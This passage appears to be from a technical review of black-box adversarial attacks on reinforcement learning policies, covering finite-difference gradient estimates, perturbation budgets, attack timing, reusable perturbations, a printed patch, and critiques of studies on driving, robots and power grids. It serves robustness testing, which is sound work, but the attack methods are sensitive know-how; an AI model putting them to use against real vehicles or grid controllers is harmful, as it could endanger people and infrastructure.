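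An attacker can also stop when the run starts to repeat itself. If α is fixed and a point gives the same gradient at every visit, a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same loop forever. In the two-input example with ε = 0.03, the second step reaches (0.77, 0.47) and the third stays there, so further steps change nothing. This check works with central differences on every input, but not with random directions, because a second visit to the same point would produce a different estimate. A loop shows only that this run is stuck, and another start might succeed.

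The last point of a run isn't always the best. In the one-reading example, suppose α is 0.04. The first step goes from 0.50 to 0.46, where the action changes. The slope there has the opposite sign, so the second step returns to 0.50. After ten steps, the attack ends at the clean observation and appears to have failed.

The attacker should therefore keep the best point found. Which point is best depends on the goal, since the first perturbation that changes the action may be harmless. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, test FGSM from several random starts, keeping either the first perturbation that changes the action or the one with the lowest estimated Q-value. The attacker should compute that Q-value from the clean observation, as explained for the loss D. With continuous actions, no single change marks success,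 so the attacker keeps the point with the lowest loss.

### Projection compared with a penalty

Instead of clipping the perturbation, some attacks add a loss term that grows with its size. Zhang, Azad and colleagues did this in their lane-changing attack, and acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a small perturbation. They tuned the step size to keep the "distortion" within 0.2. But their distortion term squares each change, so if 0.2 is the value of that term, a single reading could change by as much as 0.45.

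The two-input example shows how sensitive a penalty is to its weight. Let the attacker minimise the margin plus λ times the sum of the squared changes, aiming to stay within 0.05:

| Weight λ | Change in $x_1$ | Change in $x_2$ | Within 0.05? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.095 | −0.050 | No | B |
| 21 | −0.050 | −0.024 | Yes | B, by 0.002 |
| 40 | −0.027 | −0.013 | Yes | A |

A penalty weight that works for this observation would be wrong for one with steeper or shallower slopes. A penalty suits an attacker who wants a small perturbation but has no fixed limit. To support a claim such as "robust up to ε = 0.05", the tester needs to use projection, or at least clip at the end and check the action again.

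Pan and colleagues mention that an attacker can guarantee the limit without clipping by writing the perturbation as η = ε tanh(w) and adjusting w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, η can't exceed ε. But η approaches the limit slowly, and w has to reach about 2.65 before the perturbation uses 99% of the budget. The attacker still has to keep the inputs in their valid range.

### What ε means for each reading

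Wang's ε of 4 is measured on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so it is the same budget as an ε of about 0.016 on a scale of 0 to 1. Rescaling inside the policy's code can cause confusion that is harder to notice. If the code divides each pixel by a standard deviation of 0.25, adding 0.016 afterward changes the original image by only 0.004.

When the inputs are sensor readings, a single ε can be reasonable for one reading and absurd for another. Nie and colleagues tested budgets up to 0.2 on four small control tasks, including one in which a car must climb a hill. The car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so unless they rescaled the readings first, an ε of 0.2 would let the attacker report any possible speed and some impossible ones. In the lane-changing attack, positions run from −100 to 100 metres before scaling. If scaling maps them to the range −1 to 1, a change of 0.2 shifts a nearby car's reported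 position by 20 metres. It is better to give each reading its own limit $\epsilon_i$, based on its sensor's plausible error, and clip each one separately. Zhang and colleagues' definition of the attack allows this, since the set of permitted observations can depend on the task.

Limiting the change to each reading separately doesn't keep the readings consistent with each other. The delivery vehicle reports its travel time, distance, battery charge, fuel use and GPS position. FGSM changes each reading according to the gradient for that reading, so the altered data could show total fuel use falling from one minute to the next, which a simple check on the incoming data would detect.

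Robot observations often encode a joint angle θ as the pair (cos θ, sin θ), whose squares must add up to 1. With ε = 0.2, the attack could change the clean pair at θ = 0 from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.2), which no angle produces. The attacker can avoid this by perturbing θ itself and recomputing both numbers. A limit of 0.2 on each number then allows θ to change by about 0.2 radians, or 11.5 degrees. The attacker also has to estimate only one slope for the joint instead of two, which halves the queries.

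Whether to add such constraints depends on what the tester wants to learn. An attack without them has more freedom, so it is a harder test of the policy. But if the attack succeeds only with readings that no working sensor could produce together, adding a consistency check on the inputs may be easier than retraining the policy.

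## Attacking a sequence of decisions in time

A game or a robot keeps running while the attacker computes. At one millisecond per query, the 14,112 queries for one gradient estimate take 14 seconds if they run one after another. An Atari game runs at 60 frames a second, so a policy that acts on every fourth frame makes a decision every 67 milliseconds. By the time the estimate is ready, the observation it was computed for is more than 200 decisions old.

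Tekgul, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, measured how much time an attacker has. For a DQN playing Pong, 16.3 milliseconds remain between two frames after subtracting the policy's own computing time. FGSM with exact gradients took 1.3 milliseconds. At one millisecond per query, an attacker using finite differences could make only 16 queries in that time.

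Even a short observation can require too many queries to attack in time. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) attacked simulated four-legged robots that read 34 numbers and choose an action every 10 milliseconds. Central differences would need 68 queries, two for each number, which at 1 millisecond per query would take almost seven control steps.

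An attacker with a local copy of the policy can save time by running the queries in batches. If the hardware evaluates 1,000 observations together in 5 milliseconds, 14,112 queries take 15 batches and 75 milliseconds, slightly more than the time available for one Pong decision. Ten PGD steps would take ten times as long because they have to run one after another. Batching isn't possible with an online service that answers one query at a time.

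A tester can pause the simulator between decisions, so each attack can take as long as the tester is willing to wait. At one millisecond per query, attacking 500 frames with one gradient estimate each takes about two hours. The result applies to an attacker with unlimited time between decisions, which is a useful worst case but does not predict how well the attack would work on a moving robot.

### Frames already in memory

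When a policy receives the last four frames as input, each new frame stays in the input for several decisions. An attack that computes a new perturbation for all four frames at every decision must therefore rewrite frames the policy has already stored. Tekgul and colleagues consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who can write to the policy's memory doesn't need small perturbations.

An attacker who can alter only the incoming frame can add the same perturbation r to every frame. All four planes then contain r, whichever frames they hold. The slope of the loss for pixel i of r is the sum of that pixel's slopes in the four planes:

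$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{j,i}}$$

The attacker can measure this sum directly by changing pixel i in all four planes at once, which keeps the count at 14,112 queries.

Recurrent policies carry memory from one step to the next, so their output depends on more than the current observation. Before each probe, the attacker has to set the copy's memory to match the live policy's, or the estimated slopes will apply to a different situation. One altered observation can also affect later decisions through the memory, and a single-step gradient doesn't capture this effect. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn a model of their environment, includes attacks on every nth frame to test whether the agent's memory amplifies occasional disturbances.

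### One perturbation for the rest of the episode

Pan and colleagues avoid computing a new perturbation at every decision by reusing one. Their sequential attack estimates the gradient on each of the first k frames, leaves those frames unaltered, and averages the estimates:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{t=1}^{k}\hat g_t, \qquad \eta = -\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar g)$$

The attack then adds η to every later frame. With k = 10, this takes 141,120 queries for the whole episode, 2% of what 500 separate estimates would need.

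The attack relies on each pixel's slope keeping the same sign from frame to frame. If a pixel's slopes on three frames are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, lowering the pixel's value helps the attack on all three. If they are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, the average is −0.07, so the attack raises the value, which weakens the attack on the first frame. The attack targets the lowest-valued action, which can also differ between frames, so the average may combine slopes for different target actions.

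In the driving simulator TORCS, one perturbation was enough. The unattacked policy earned 571.4 over 500 frames. These are the rewards at ε = 0.05, including the unaltered first k frames:

| Fixed perturbation | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 581.7 | 604.2 |
| Average of exact gradients | 8.6 | 22.6 |
| Average of finite-difference gradients | 9.4 | 27.4 |

Random noise did no harm, so the direction of the perturbation matters as well as its size. Finite differences did almost as well as exact gradients. Recomputing the perturbation for every frame with finite differences gave a reward of 11.9, but this and 9.4 are both so close to zero that the difference is weak evidence of which attack is stronger. The reward was higher at k = 60, but the car also drove undisturbed for 50 frames longer, so the result doesn't show that averaging more frames weakens the perturbation.

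Pan and colleagues classify this attack as real-time, but that is true only after the perturbation has been computed. The 141,120 queries would take more than two minutes at a millisecond each, yet the experiment applies the perturbation from the next frame onwards. Tekgul and colleagues found that even the version with exact gradients took between 5.3 and 7.2 seconds on Pong, depending on the policy, so the attacker would have to freeze the game or miss 102 decisions on average.

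Tekgul and colleagues removed the delay by recording one episode, computing the perturbation from it, and reusing that perturbation in later episodes. Adding it to a frame takes 0.027 milliseconds. At ε = 0.01, the perturbation reduced a Pong DQN's game score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. They copied the policy's weights, but an attacker who can query a local copy for its output scores could estimate the same perturbation from recorded observations. The number of queries would then affect only the preparation time. This is the version of the finite-difference attack most worth testing on a system that acts in real time.

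Its main weakness is that later episodes have to resemble the recorded one, as they predictably do in Atari games. As a harder test, Tekgul and colleagues used an averaged gradient to attack an image classifier on unrelated photographs, and it fooled the classifier on at most 30% of them. They compare this with a published 78% for a method that builds one perturbation over repeated passes through the images, adding the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image it still gets right.

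An attacker can also reuse a perturbation for several frames. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, used FGSM on a Pong policy with 42 by 42 pixel frames. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and applying it until the next update worked as well as computing one for every frame. Perturbing only every tenth frame did not work well. With finite differences, reusing each perturbation for ten frames would take 3,528 queries per update, or about 353 per frame.

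Researchers are still working on sharing perturbations across frames. *CIVA* (2026) describes multi-step PGD on every frame as computationally demanding, even with exact gradients, and proposes a perturbation with few parameters that all frames share.

### Combining reuse with fewer probes

Pan and colleagues also combined the fixed perturbation with SFD, which probes only part of each image. They ran SFD on 12 frames selected from the first 60. In TORCS at ε = 0.05, the reward was 492 with 10 rounds of SFD, 334 with 40 rounds and 29 with 100 rounds. When SFD computed a new perturbation for every frame, 40 rounds reduced the reward to 43. A perturbation that must work on hundreds of frames seems to need a more complete gradient estimate.

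With 100 rounds, the combined attack uses about 71,000 queries per episode. Its results in four other environments were mixed:

| Environment | No attack | New perturbation every frame, ε = 0.005 | Fixed with SFD, ε = 0.005 | New perturbation every frame, ε = 0.01 | Fixed with SFD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 | −13.0 | −9.0 |
| Enduro, a racing game | 43.0 | 2.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
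| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 8,257.1 | 6,173.8 | 8,263.6 | 1,273.6 | 1,498.4 |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 3,061.4 | 1,731.2 | 1,843.5 | 1,711.3 | 1,718.8 |

(The attacks in the "every frame" columns used full finite differences.)

On HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005, the fixed perturbation had no effect. A runner's joint readings rise and fall with every stride, so the slopes may change sign too often for one perturbation to work. SFD could also be responsible, since neighbouring readings in a robot's observation need not have similar slopes. The experiment introduced the fixed perturbation and SFD together, so it cannot separate these explanations. At ε = 0.01, the same attack removed more than four fifths of the reward, so testing only the smaller budget would have been misleading.

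The best number of frames to average also varies between games. In the 2019 version of the paper, Pan and colleagues report that 10 frames were enough for a strong attack on Pong, but 160 worked better than 10 or 60 on Enduro. A tester should try several values before concluding that a fixed perturbation fails.

### Choosing frames by the spread of their action values

The 12 frames in the combined attack were the fifth of the first 60 whose action values had the highest variance. The idea is that a wide spread of values means that the choice of action matters. To test it, Pan and colleagues also used the fifth with the lowest variance, with full finite differences in both cases. These are the TORCS rewards at ε = 0.05:

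| Frames averaged | k = 10 | k = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| All k | 9.4 | 27.4 |
| Highest-variance fifth | 400.8 | 30.3 |
| Lowest-variance fifth | 571.6 | 302.5 |

High-variance frames were clearly better than low-variance ones, but neither was compared with 12 frames chosen at random, so low-variance frames may simply be unusually bad. The selection also didn't save queries over the simplest alternative, averaging all of the first 10 frames. That took 141,120 queries and left a reward of 9.4, while averaging the selected 12 took 169,344 and left a reward of 30.3.

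The paper supports the selection rule with a corollary, which states that altering the observation at a step where the action values vary more lowers the expected return at least as much as altering it at a step where they vary less. This is false without further assumptions. Suppose that three actions have values of 5, 5 and −5 at one step, and 3, 0 and 0 at another, and that the policy takes the first action at both. The variances are 33.3 and 3. Switching the policy to the second action does not lower the expected return at the high-variance step, but lowers it by 3 at the other.

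The proof in the 2019 version adds the assumption that the range of values is also larger at the high-variance step. The example satisfies this assumption too, with ranges of 10 and 3. But the proof holds only if the attack always forces the worst action, so that the loss equals the range. In that case the attacker should choose frames by range, because variance can give the wrong order. For example, the values 3, 3, −3 and −3 have a larger variance than 4, 0, 0 and −4 (12 versus 10.7) but a smaller range (6 versus 8). Discounting can also reverse the order if the high-variance step comes much later.

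A larger gap is that the corollary is about the damage from altering one frame, while the experiment uses the selected frames only to compute a perturbation for other frames. The TORCS results are therefore evidence that variance works as a practical rule in one simulator, but they don't confirm the corollary.

### Why a changed action may cost nothing

The same arithmetic applies to a whole episode. Let $a^*_t$ be the policy's preferred action at step t and $a'_t$ the action it takes under attack. If Q gives the true values of acting without further interference, the expected discounted return that the attack removes is

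$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bigl(Q(o_t, a^*_t) - Q(o_t, a'_t)\bigr)\right]$$

where $o_t$ is the clean observation in the situation that the attacked policy has actually reached. Each term is D, the damage from one decision. The next term starts from wherever that decision led, so the sum counts every loss once.

An attack can change nearly every action and do little harm if each replacement is almost as good as the original. In Pong, moving the paddle the wrong way while the ball is at the far end of the screen matters very little because there is time to move back, but one wrong move as the ball arrives can lose a point.

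For an attacker limited to small perturbations, the actions that are easiest to change tend to matter least. The least harmful switch, to the second-best action, loses exactly the margin between the two actions' values, and the perturbation has to overcome that same margin. Small losses can still add up, and they can lead to a situation where the next mistake does more damage, such as when a car is close to the edge of the road.

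Zhang, Duan and colleagues similarly argue that when an attack tries to change the policy's behaviour as much as possible, the agent can often find other actions that perform about as well. In their demonstration with a wheeled robot, a perturbation spread evenly over all the readings bent the robot's path slightly, but it still reached its goal. Concentrating the same perturbation budget on the readings for what lay ahead sent the robot into hazards.

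However, their formal conditions for a successful attack don't explain the difference. The conditions measure changed behaviour by adding up the differences between the action probabilities with and without the attack. Each set of probabilities sums to 1, so this measure, as printed, is always zero.

The paper's robot experiments are more useful. On one four-legged robot, random noise cut the average reward by 1.5%, 20 steps of PGD cut it by 25.5%, and an attack trained to lower the return cut it by 33.9%.

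### When to attack

If a few decisions account for most of the return, an attacker can target only those. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attack only when the policy strongly prefers one action. They measure this preference as the difference between the highest and lowest action probabilities, and attack when it exceeds a threshold. For a DQN, they first convert the action values to probabilities with the softmax function. Across five Atari games, attacking an average of 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them.

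The rule takes one query per decision, but it can choose badly for the same reason as variance. For the two steps in the earlier example:

| Action values | Variance | Preference gap | Cost of switching to the second action | Cost of switching to the worst action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, −5 | 33.3 | 0.50 | 0 | 10 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 | 3 | 3 |

Variance is the right criterion for choosing which step to attack if the attack can force the worst action, but the preference gap is the right one if it can only force the second-ranked action. A tester can check which case applies by recording the actions that the perturbations produce.

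Kos and Song instead attack only when the forecast of future reward is high, which in Pong means the agent is close to winning a point. This altered about 120 frames per episode and did much more damage than altering every tenth frame, which altered about 125. *Minimalistic Attacks* also skips frames that contribute little to the reward, partly because an attacker may have limited communication with the system.

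Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that such rules are based on a single step and ignore what follows. Their critical point attack uses a learned model to predict the next few states under every possible sequence of forced actions. It attacks only if one of those sequences would lead to a sufficiently bad state, such as a car far from the centre of the road. It needed to alter one step in TORCS and two in Pong and Breakout. However, it requires a model of the environment, a measure of danger for each task and perturbations that can force a chosen action. Finite differences within a small budget can't guarantee such perturbations.

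A policy that outputs a single torque has no preference gaps, so attacks on robots need other timing rules. *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes one for continuous control and criticises earlier heuristics for lacking a theoretical basis. In *Understanding Minimal-Time Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Krish and Rahmati (2025) question whether an attacker could interfere at scattered moments, so they allow only a short run of consecutive steps. On simulated robots, this was as effective as attacking at separate critical moments. They also found situations in which the assumptions behind critical moments failed. Several pushes in a row may topple a balancing robot more easily than the same number spread out.

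Schott and colleagues note that timing rules reduce how many perturbations an attacker must compute. For a finite-difference attacker, this lowers the total query count, but the attacker must still finish thousands of queries before the critical decision passes. Preparing a fixed perturbation in advance and switching it on at critical moments would avoid this time pressure and alter fewer frames. However, Kos and Song's result for every tenth frame shows that badly timed interruptions can remove most of the attack's effect.

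### A printed patch and a small robot

Pan and colleagues also tried a perturbation in the physical world. They trained a DQN to drive an Anki Vector, a small toy robot with a camera, around a closed playground. The robot could go forward, turn left or turn right, and received 3 points for moving forward and −10 for a collision.

A printed patch has to work despite inaccurate printer colours, camera noise and small placement errors. The attack therefore minimises the loss over many versions of the same image. Each version shows a different rectangular part of the perturbed image, with random changes in brightness, contrast and rotation. The loss pushes the policy towards the action with the lowest value on the original image. With n₁ rectangles and n₂ sets of changes, each evaluation of this loss takes n₁ × n₂ queries, so reducing queries through SFD and averaging over frames becomes more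 important.

They printed the result, cropped a patch from it and mounted the patch in five positions, with the robot viewing it from 50 angles between −60 and 60 degrees. These are the success rates over all angles:

| Patch | Front | Left | Right | Above | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Finite differences with SFD | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

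The black-box patch did nearly as well as the white-box one in front of the robot, but the gap was wider above and below it. So a patch made with estimated gradients can still work when printed and seen through a real camera, about half the time in the best position.

The results don't include a plain or randomly coloured patch for comparison. Any object in front of the camera covers part of the view and might change the robot's action, so the share of these successes that comes from the computed pattern is unknown. The patch is also visible and falls outside the small budgets of the simulated attacks, but the attacker only has to place it where the robot will see it and doesn't need to alter the robot's data stream. The success rates are calculated over views of the patch, and a robot that turns the wrong way once in an open playground may lose very little reward.

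## How much damage the attacks did in experiments

At least four studies have used finite differences to attack a policy one observation at a time and measured the effect on its return. Three were discussed earlier: Pan and colleagues on games, robots and a driving simulator, Wang and colleagues on a delivery vehicle, and Zhang, Azad and colleagues on lane changing. In the fourth, *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues attacked controllers for simulated electricity grids. All four report serious damage, but their attacks differ in so many ways that a bigger drop in return in one study doesn't mean a better attack.

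### What each attack consisted of

| | Pan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Zhang, Azad and colleagues | Chen, Arnold and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | DQN and DDPG | DQN | DQN and DDPG | PPO, A2C (another actor-critic method) and a DQN variant |
| Inputs | Image planes of 84 × 84, or robot readings | 7 readings | Positions and speeds of fewer than 30 vehicles | Grid measurements, number not stated |
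| Loss | Towards the lowest-valued action | Away from the preferred action | Towards a chosen action, plus a size penalty | Away from the original action |
| Estimator | Central differences | Central differences, h = 0.0001 | Random directions, one-sided | Central differences, h not stated |
| Steps | Apparently one | One (FGSM) | Up to 100, no projection | Repeated, with projection |
| Budget | ε from 0.005 to 0.1 | Several values of ε | "Distortion" within 0.2, by tuning | ε = 0.05 |
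| Noise control | None for these attacks | Two kinds | None | One kind |
| Runs per figure | Not stated | 52 trips | 100 episodes | 200 test samples |

Pan and colleagues don't state how many steps they took, but 14,112 queries per image pay for only one gradient estimate.

No published study seems to combine finite differences, projected steps and the simplest preferred-action loss, which is the Q-value of the preferred action. Wang and colleagues used finite differences and a loss on the preferred action, but took only one step. Liu and colleagues took projected steps using a critic's value for the policy's action, but computed exact gradients instead of estimating them.

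The grid study comes closest to combining all three parts. Its printed update is signed PGD with central differences. For discrete actions, its loss is the cross-entropy between the altered action probabilities and the original policy, but it is unclear from the paper how the original policy is represented. If it is probability 1 on the preferred action, the loss is the preferred-action cross-entropy, and the attack has all three parts in a broader sense. If it is the softmax probabilities, the slope is zero at the clean observation, where the printed algorithm starts. The printed loop repeats while the perturbation stays within ε. If ε limits the largest change, the projection guarantees this, so the loop would never end. Chen, Arnold and colleagues released their code, which is worth checking before building on this attack.

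Schott and colleagues note that most black-box versions of gradient attacks train an imitation of the policy and attack the imitation. This is one reason there are few finite-difference results.

### Estimated gradients against exact ones

Pan and colleagues compared finite differences with FGSM on exact gradients and with a transfer attack, which computes FGSM perturbations on a surrogate and applies them to the real policy. These are the rewards over the first 500 frames:

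| Environment | ε | No attack | Exact gradients | Finite differences | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | 0.05 | 571.4 | 5.8 | 11.9 | 45.2 |
| TORCS | 0.10 | 571.4 | 5.9 | 14.9 | 18.6 |
| Pong | 0.005 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −14.0 |
| Pong | 0.01 | 6.0 | −14.0 | −13.0 | −14.0 |
| Enduro | 0.005 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Enduro | 0.01 | 43.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.005 | 8,257.1 | 3,447.6 | 6,173.8 | 2,149.7 |
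| HalfCheetah | 0.01 | 8,257.1 | 980.1 | 1,273.6 | 1,021.5 |
| Hopper | 0.005 | 3,061.4 | 1,703.0 | 1,731.2 | 1,736.8 |
| Hopper | 0.01 | 3,061.4 | 1,687.2 | 1,711.3 | 1,694.4 |

In TORCS at ε = 0.05, attacks using finite-difference gradients removed 98% of the reward, compared with 99% for exact gradients and 92% for transfer attacks. A tester who can query a policy's scores can therefore do severe damage without access to its weights.

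The table is weak evidence that estimated gradients work as well as exact ones, because in most rows every attack ends at about the same score, and doubling ε hardly changes it. A Pong paddle that misses every ball can't do any worse, so two attacks that both cause this look equally strong even if one would have worked at a tenth of the budget. The attacks are easiest to tell apart on HalfCheetah at ε = 0.005, where the finite-difference attack removed 25% of the reward, the exact-gradient attack 58% and the transfer attack 74%.

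It's hard to say what went wrong on HalfCheetah. The robot's standard observation has only 17 numbers, so central differences need 34 queries, and the estimate should be accurate unless h was badly chosen. The paper doesn't give h. It also doesn't give the loss used for the exact-gradient attack on robots, so the two columns may differ in loss as well as in gradient. The exact-gradient attack did less damage than the transfer attack in the same row, which suggests that the single step was a poor fit to the loss there, or that scores vary a lot between runs.

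Pan and colleagues concluded in 2019 that finite differences beat transfer in TORCS. Finite differences did better in both TORCS rows of the reward tables, but each method did better in five of the ten rows overall. The tables have no error bars. In the sequential TORCS experiments, random perturbations did no harm, and runs with them scored up to 33 points above the clean run, which gives some idea of the run-to-run variation. The gap between finite differences and transfer at ε = 0.05 is also 33 points. Scores near zero probably vary less than scores near 600, but one unrepeated comparison isn't enough to rank the two methods.

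The total reward also doesn't show what the car did, since a score of 11.9 could come from a car that crashes early or from one that barely moves. The 2019 version reports the reward for driving forward and the penalty for collisions separately, but only for two attacks with access to the weights.

The delivery-vehicle study is a cleaner test of the estimate because Wang and colleagues changed only the source of the gradient. Estimated gradients did nearly as much damage as exact ones. They also tried two surrogates, one a DQN with different weights and the other a network with a different structure and training method. Both did less damage than exact gradients, and the less similar surrogate did less than the other DQN. For this policy, querying it directly was therefore more effective than training a substitute.

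Two example trips, under FGSM and its L2 variant, illustrate the lower scores. On a 40-mile trip that needed no fuel, the attacked vehicle burned 2.65 litres. On a 50-mile trip, the policy lowered its expected trip length towards the end, when it should have raised it so that the engine would recharge the battery.

The average score is harder to interpret because the reward function subtracts 0.020 for every change of setting. An attack can therefore lower the score just by making the policy switch settings often, even if the van uses no more fuel. Wang and colleagues also point out that their attacks needn't make every trip worse. The policy had trained on the same 52 trips, so the results don't show how it would behave on unfamiliar routes. The trips are recordings, so the policy's choices affect only the battery charge, the fuel use and the current setting, and a wrong action can't take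 the van somewhere it has never been, as it can in TORCS.

### Would random noise have done the same?

Some policies fail under any disturbance, so an attack's damage should be compared with that of random noise of the same size. If the noise does as much harm, the attack has revealed no weakness that a faulty sensor wouldn't. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) calls the absence of this comparison in earlier work "a serious methodological deficiency" and argues that random jamming should have been the baseline.

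Wang and colleagues have the best control of the four studies, because they compared FGSM with two kinds of random noise. The first kind moves every reading up or down at random by exactly ε, so it differs from FGSM only in the signs. The second draws each change at random from −ε to ε. They ran each kind ten times at each ε, and FGSM did much more damage than either. This suggests that, for this policy, the extra damage comes from the estimated signs.

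The power-grid experiments used two tasks. In the voltage task, a policy sets the power from generators and batteries, and loses reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and unsafe voltages. Chen, Arnold and colleagues ran this task on a small grid with 6 connection points, called buses, and on a standard 39-bus test grid. In the topology task, a policy switches lines to keep a grid running as demand changes. The researchers also attacked a conventional controller that uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead with an approximate model of the grid. Estimating gradients by finite differences requires only the controller's inputs and outputs, so the same attack works on a controller with no neural network.

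| Task | Controller | No attack | Random noise | Finite-difference attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage, 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| Voltage, 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| Voltage, 6 buses | MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| Voltage, 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| Voltage, 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |
| Voltage, 39 buses | MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
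| Topology | DQN variant | 202.4 | 168.8 | 42.1 |

On the 6-bus grid, noise alone did about half as much damage as the attack to the PPO policy and about a sixth as much to the A2C policy. Without the noise column, all of the attack's damage would seem to be due to the gradient.

On the 39-bus grid, noise improved the PPO policy by 1.19. That is about eight times the standard error, given 200 test samples and the standard deviations in the paper, so a lucky set of test samples can't explain it. More likely, training had left this policy with poor settings, since its clean reward was also about twice as bad as the other two controllers'. The attack still did far more harm than noise on this grid, and the conventional controller lost much less than either learned policy.

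The attack as printed limits the change to each reading separately, while the noise has a limit on its L2 length. A perturbation that moves 100 readings by 0.05 each has an L2 length of 0.5, ten times that of noise with a length of 0.05. It is unclear from the paper whether the attack and the noise were the same size. If they weren't, the comparison overstates how much more damage the attack does than noise of equal size.

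The second problem is in the topology results, which also count how many steps the grid kept running. The average was 17.87 steps without an attack, 14.41 with noise and 4.86 under attack. The paper gives a standard deviation of 495.1 for the noise runs, which is impossible because 200 non-negative counts that average 14.41 can't have a standard deviation above about 204. The printed numbers may be variances, which would make the standard deviation about 22, a more plausible value.

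Pan and colleagues tested noise only as a fixed perturbation in TORCS, so they have no noise test on robots. In *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms*, Liu, Lee and Sarkar (2024) tried a range of simple disturbances that don't use gradients, and every one of them reduced the reward on HalfCheetah. Their smallest budget was 25%, much larger than the ones Pan and colleagues used, so this doesn't show that noise would matter at ε = 0.005. The nearest thing to a control at that size is the fixed perturbation from the sequential experiments, which left HalfCheetah's reward unchanged. But a robot may cope with a constant error in its readings more easily than with one that changes at every step.

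### Pushing a car towards a chosen action

Zhang, Azad and colleagues had neither a noise control nor a firm limit on the perturbation. They pushed a DQN towards "accelerate", to stop the car from changing lanes, and a DDPG policy towards full throttle and a right turn. Average rewards over 100 episodes were:

| Policy | No attack | Under attack | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 310.58 | 108.22 | 65% |
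| DDPG | 232.78 | 45.44 | 80% |

The table shows that the DQN kept about a third of its reward under attack and the DDPG policy about a fifth, although the paper's conclusion describes these rewards as "near zero". Before the attack, the policies earned only 69% and 52% of the theoretical maximum of 450.

The losses, as printed, wouldn't produce this damage reliably. For the DQN, the attack minimises the absolute difference between the values of the target action and the original action. If the original action has a value of 5 and "accelerate" has a value of 3, the loss reaches its minimum when the two are equal, say at 4 each. Any further rise in the target's value would increase the loss, so the car would accelerate only if a step happened to overshoot. Minimising the original action's value minus the target's, without the absolute value, would keep favouring the target after the tie.

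For DDPG, the loss formula printed in the paper is the distance between the action under attack and the clean action. This distance is zero when the attack does nothing, so minimising it would keep the action unchanged. The paper's text instead describes a distance to the target action, and the attacked car turned right most of the time, so the experiments presumably used that distance. Someone who copies the printed formula would get an attack that never works, and might mistake its failure for robustness in the policy.

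The paper also lacks a comparison with a car that takes the target action at every step, which would show how much damage a perfectly successful attack could do. If a car that always accelerates scores about 108, the attack on the DQN succeeded almost every time, but if it scores 20, the attack often failed. The paper doesn't report how often the attack forced the target action. The two reductions also don't show whether DQN or DDPG is more vulnerable, because DDPG's target action, a hard right turn at full throttle, may be more dangerous than the DQN's, which is to stay in lane and accelerate.

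### A few hundred queries against policies that see images

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent test of query-based attacks on policies, though it doesn't use finite differences. The researchers attacked policies that control simulated robots from images of 3 × 84 × 84 values, with ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. They compared a new attack, which trains a network to generate perturbations, with several existing ones. Two of the existing attacks, SimBA and Square Attack, are random searches that query the policy during the attack. SimBA tries small changes in random directions and keeps those that help.

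| Task | No attack | PGD, exact gradients | SimBA, 400 queries per step | Square Attack, 202 queries per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah Run | 859.3 | 150.7 | 52.2 | 182.9 |
| Walker Walk | 944.3 | 342.8 | 68.8 | 752.2 |
| Walker Run | 718.2 | 118.4 | 32.9 | 258.4 |
| Reacher Hard | 870.9 | 232.3 | 2.7 | 870.7 |
| Hopper Stand | 849.6 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 652.1 |

SimBA removed more than 92% of the reward on every task. It used about 1% of the 42,336 queries needed to estimate one full central-difference gradient for one of these images. It is therefore hard to argue that a policy is safe because its images are too large to probe pixel by pixel.

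SimBA also beat PGD with exact gradients on four of the five tasks. A random search with 400 queries shouldn't beat 20 gradient steps on a suitable loss under the same limit, so PGD probably used a poor loss. The paper's main text doesn't state the loss for either attack. Another exact-gradient attack in the same study, which maximises the change in action, left rewards of 29 on Cheetah Run and 26 on Reacher Hard, compared with 151 and 232 for PGD. White-box results are therefore not a reliable upper limit on damage, although Pan and colleagues suggest treating them as one.

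The two random searches also had very different effects on Reacher Hard. Square Attack had no effect, while SimBA destroyed the policy's performance, so a tester who had tried only Square Attack would have reported that the policy was robust. SimBA had about twice as many queries, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Huang, Jin and colleagues did not include finite differences or random noise in the comparison, so how many queries a finite-difference attack would need on these policies is still unknown. Fan and colleagues didn't measure this in their 2026 robot study either, because their attacker makes no queries.

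### What a handful of runs can establish

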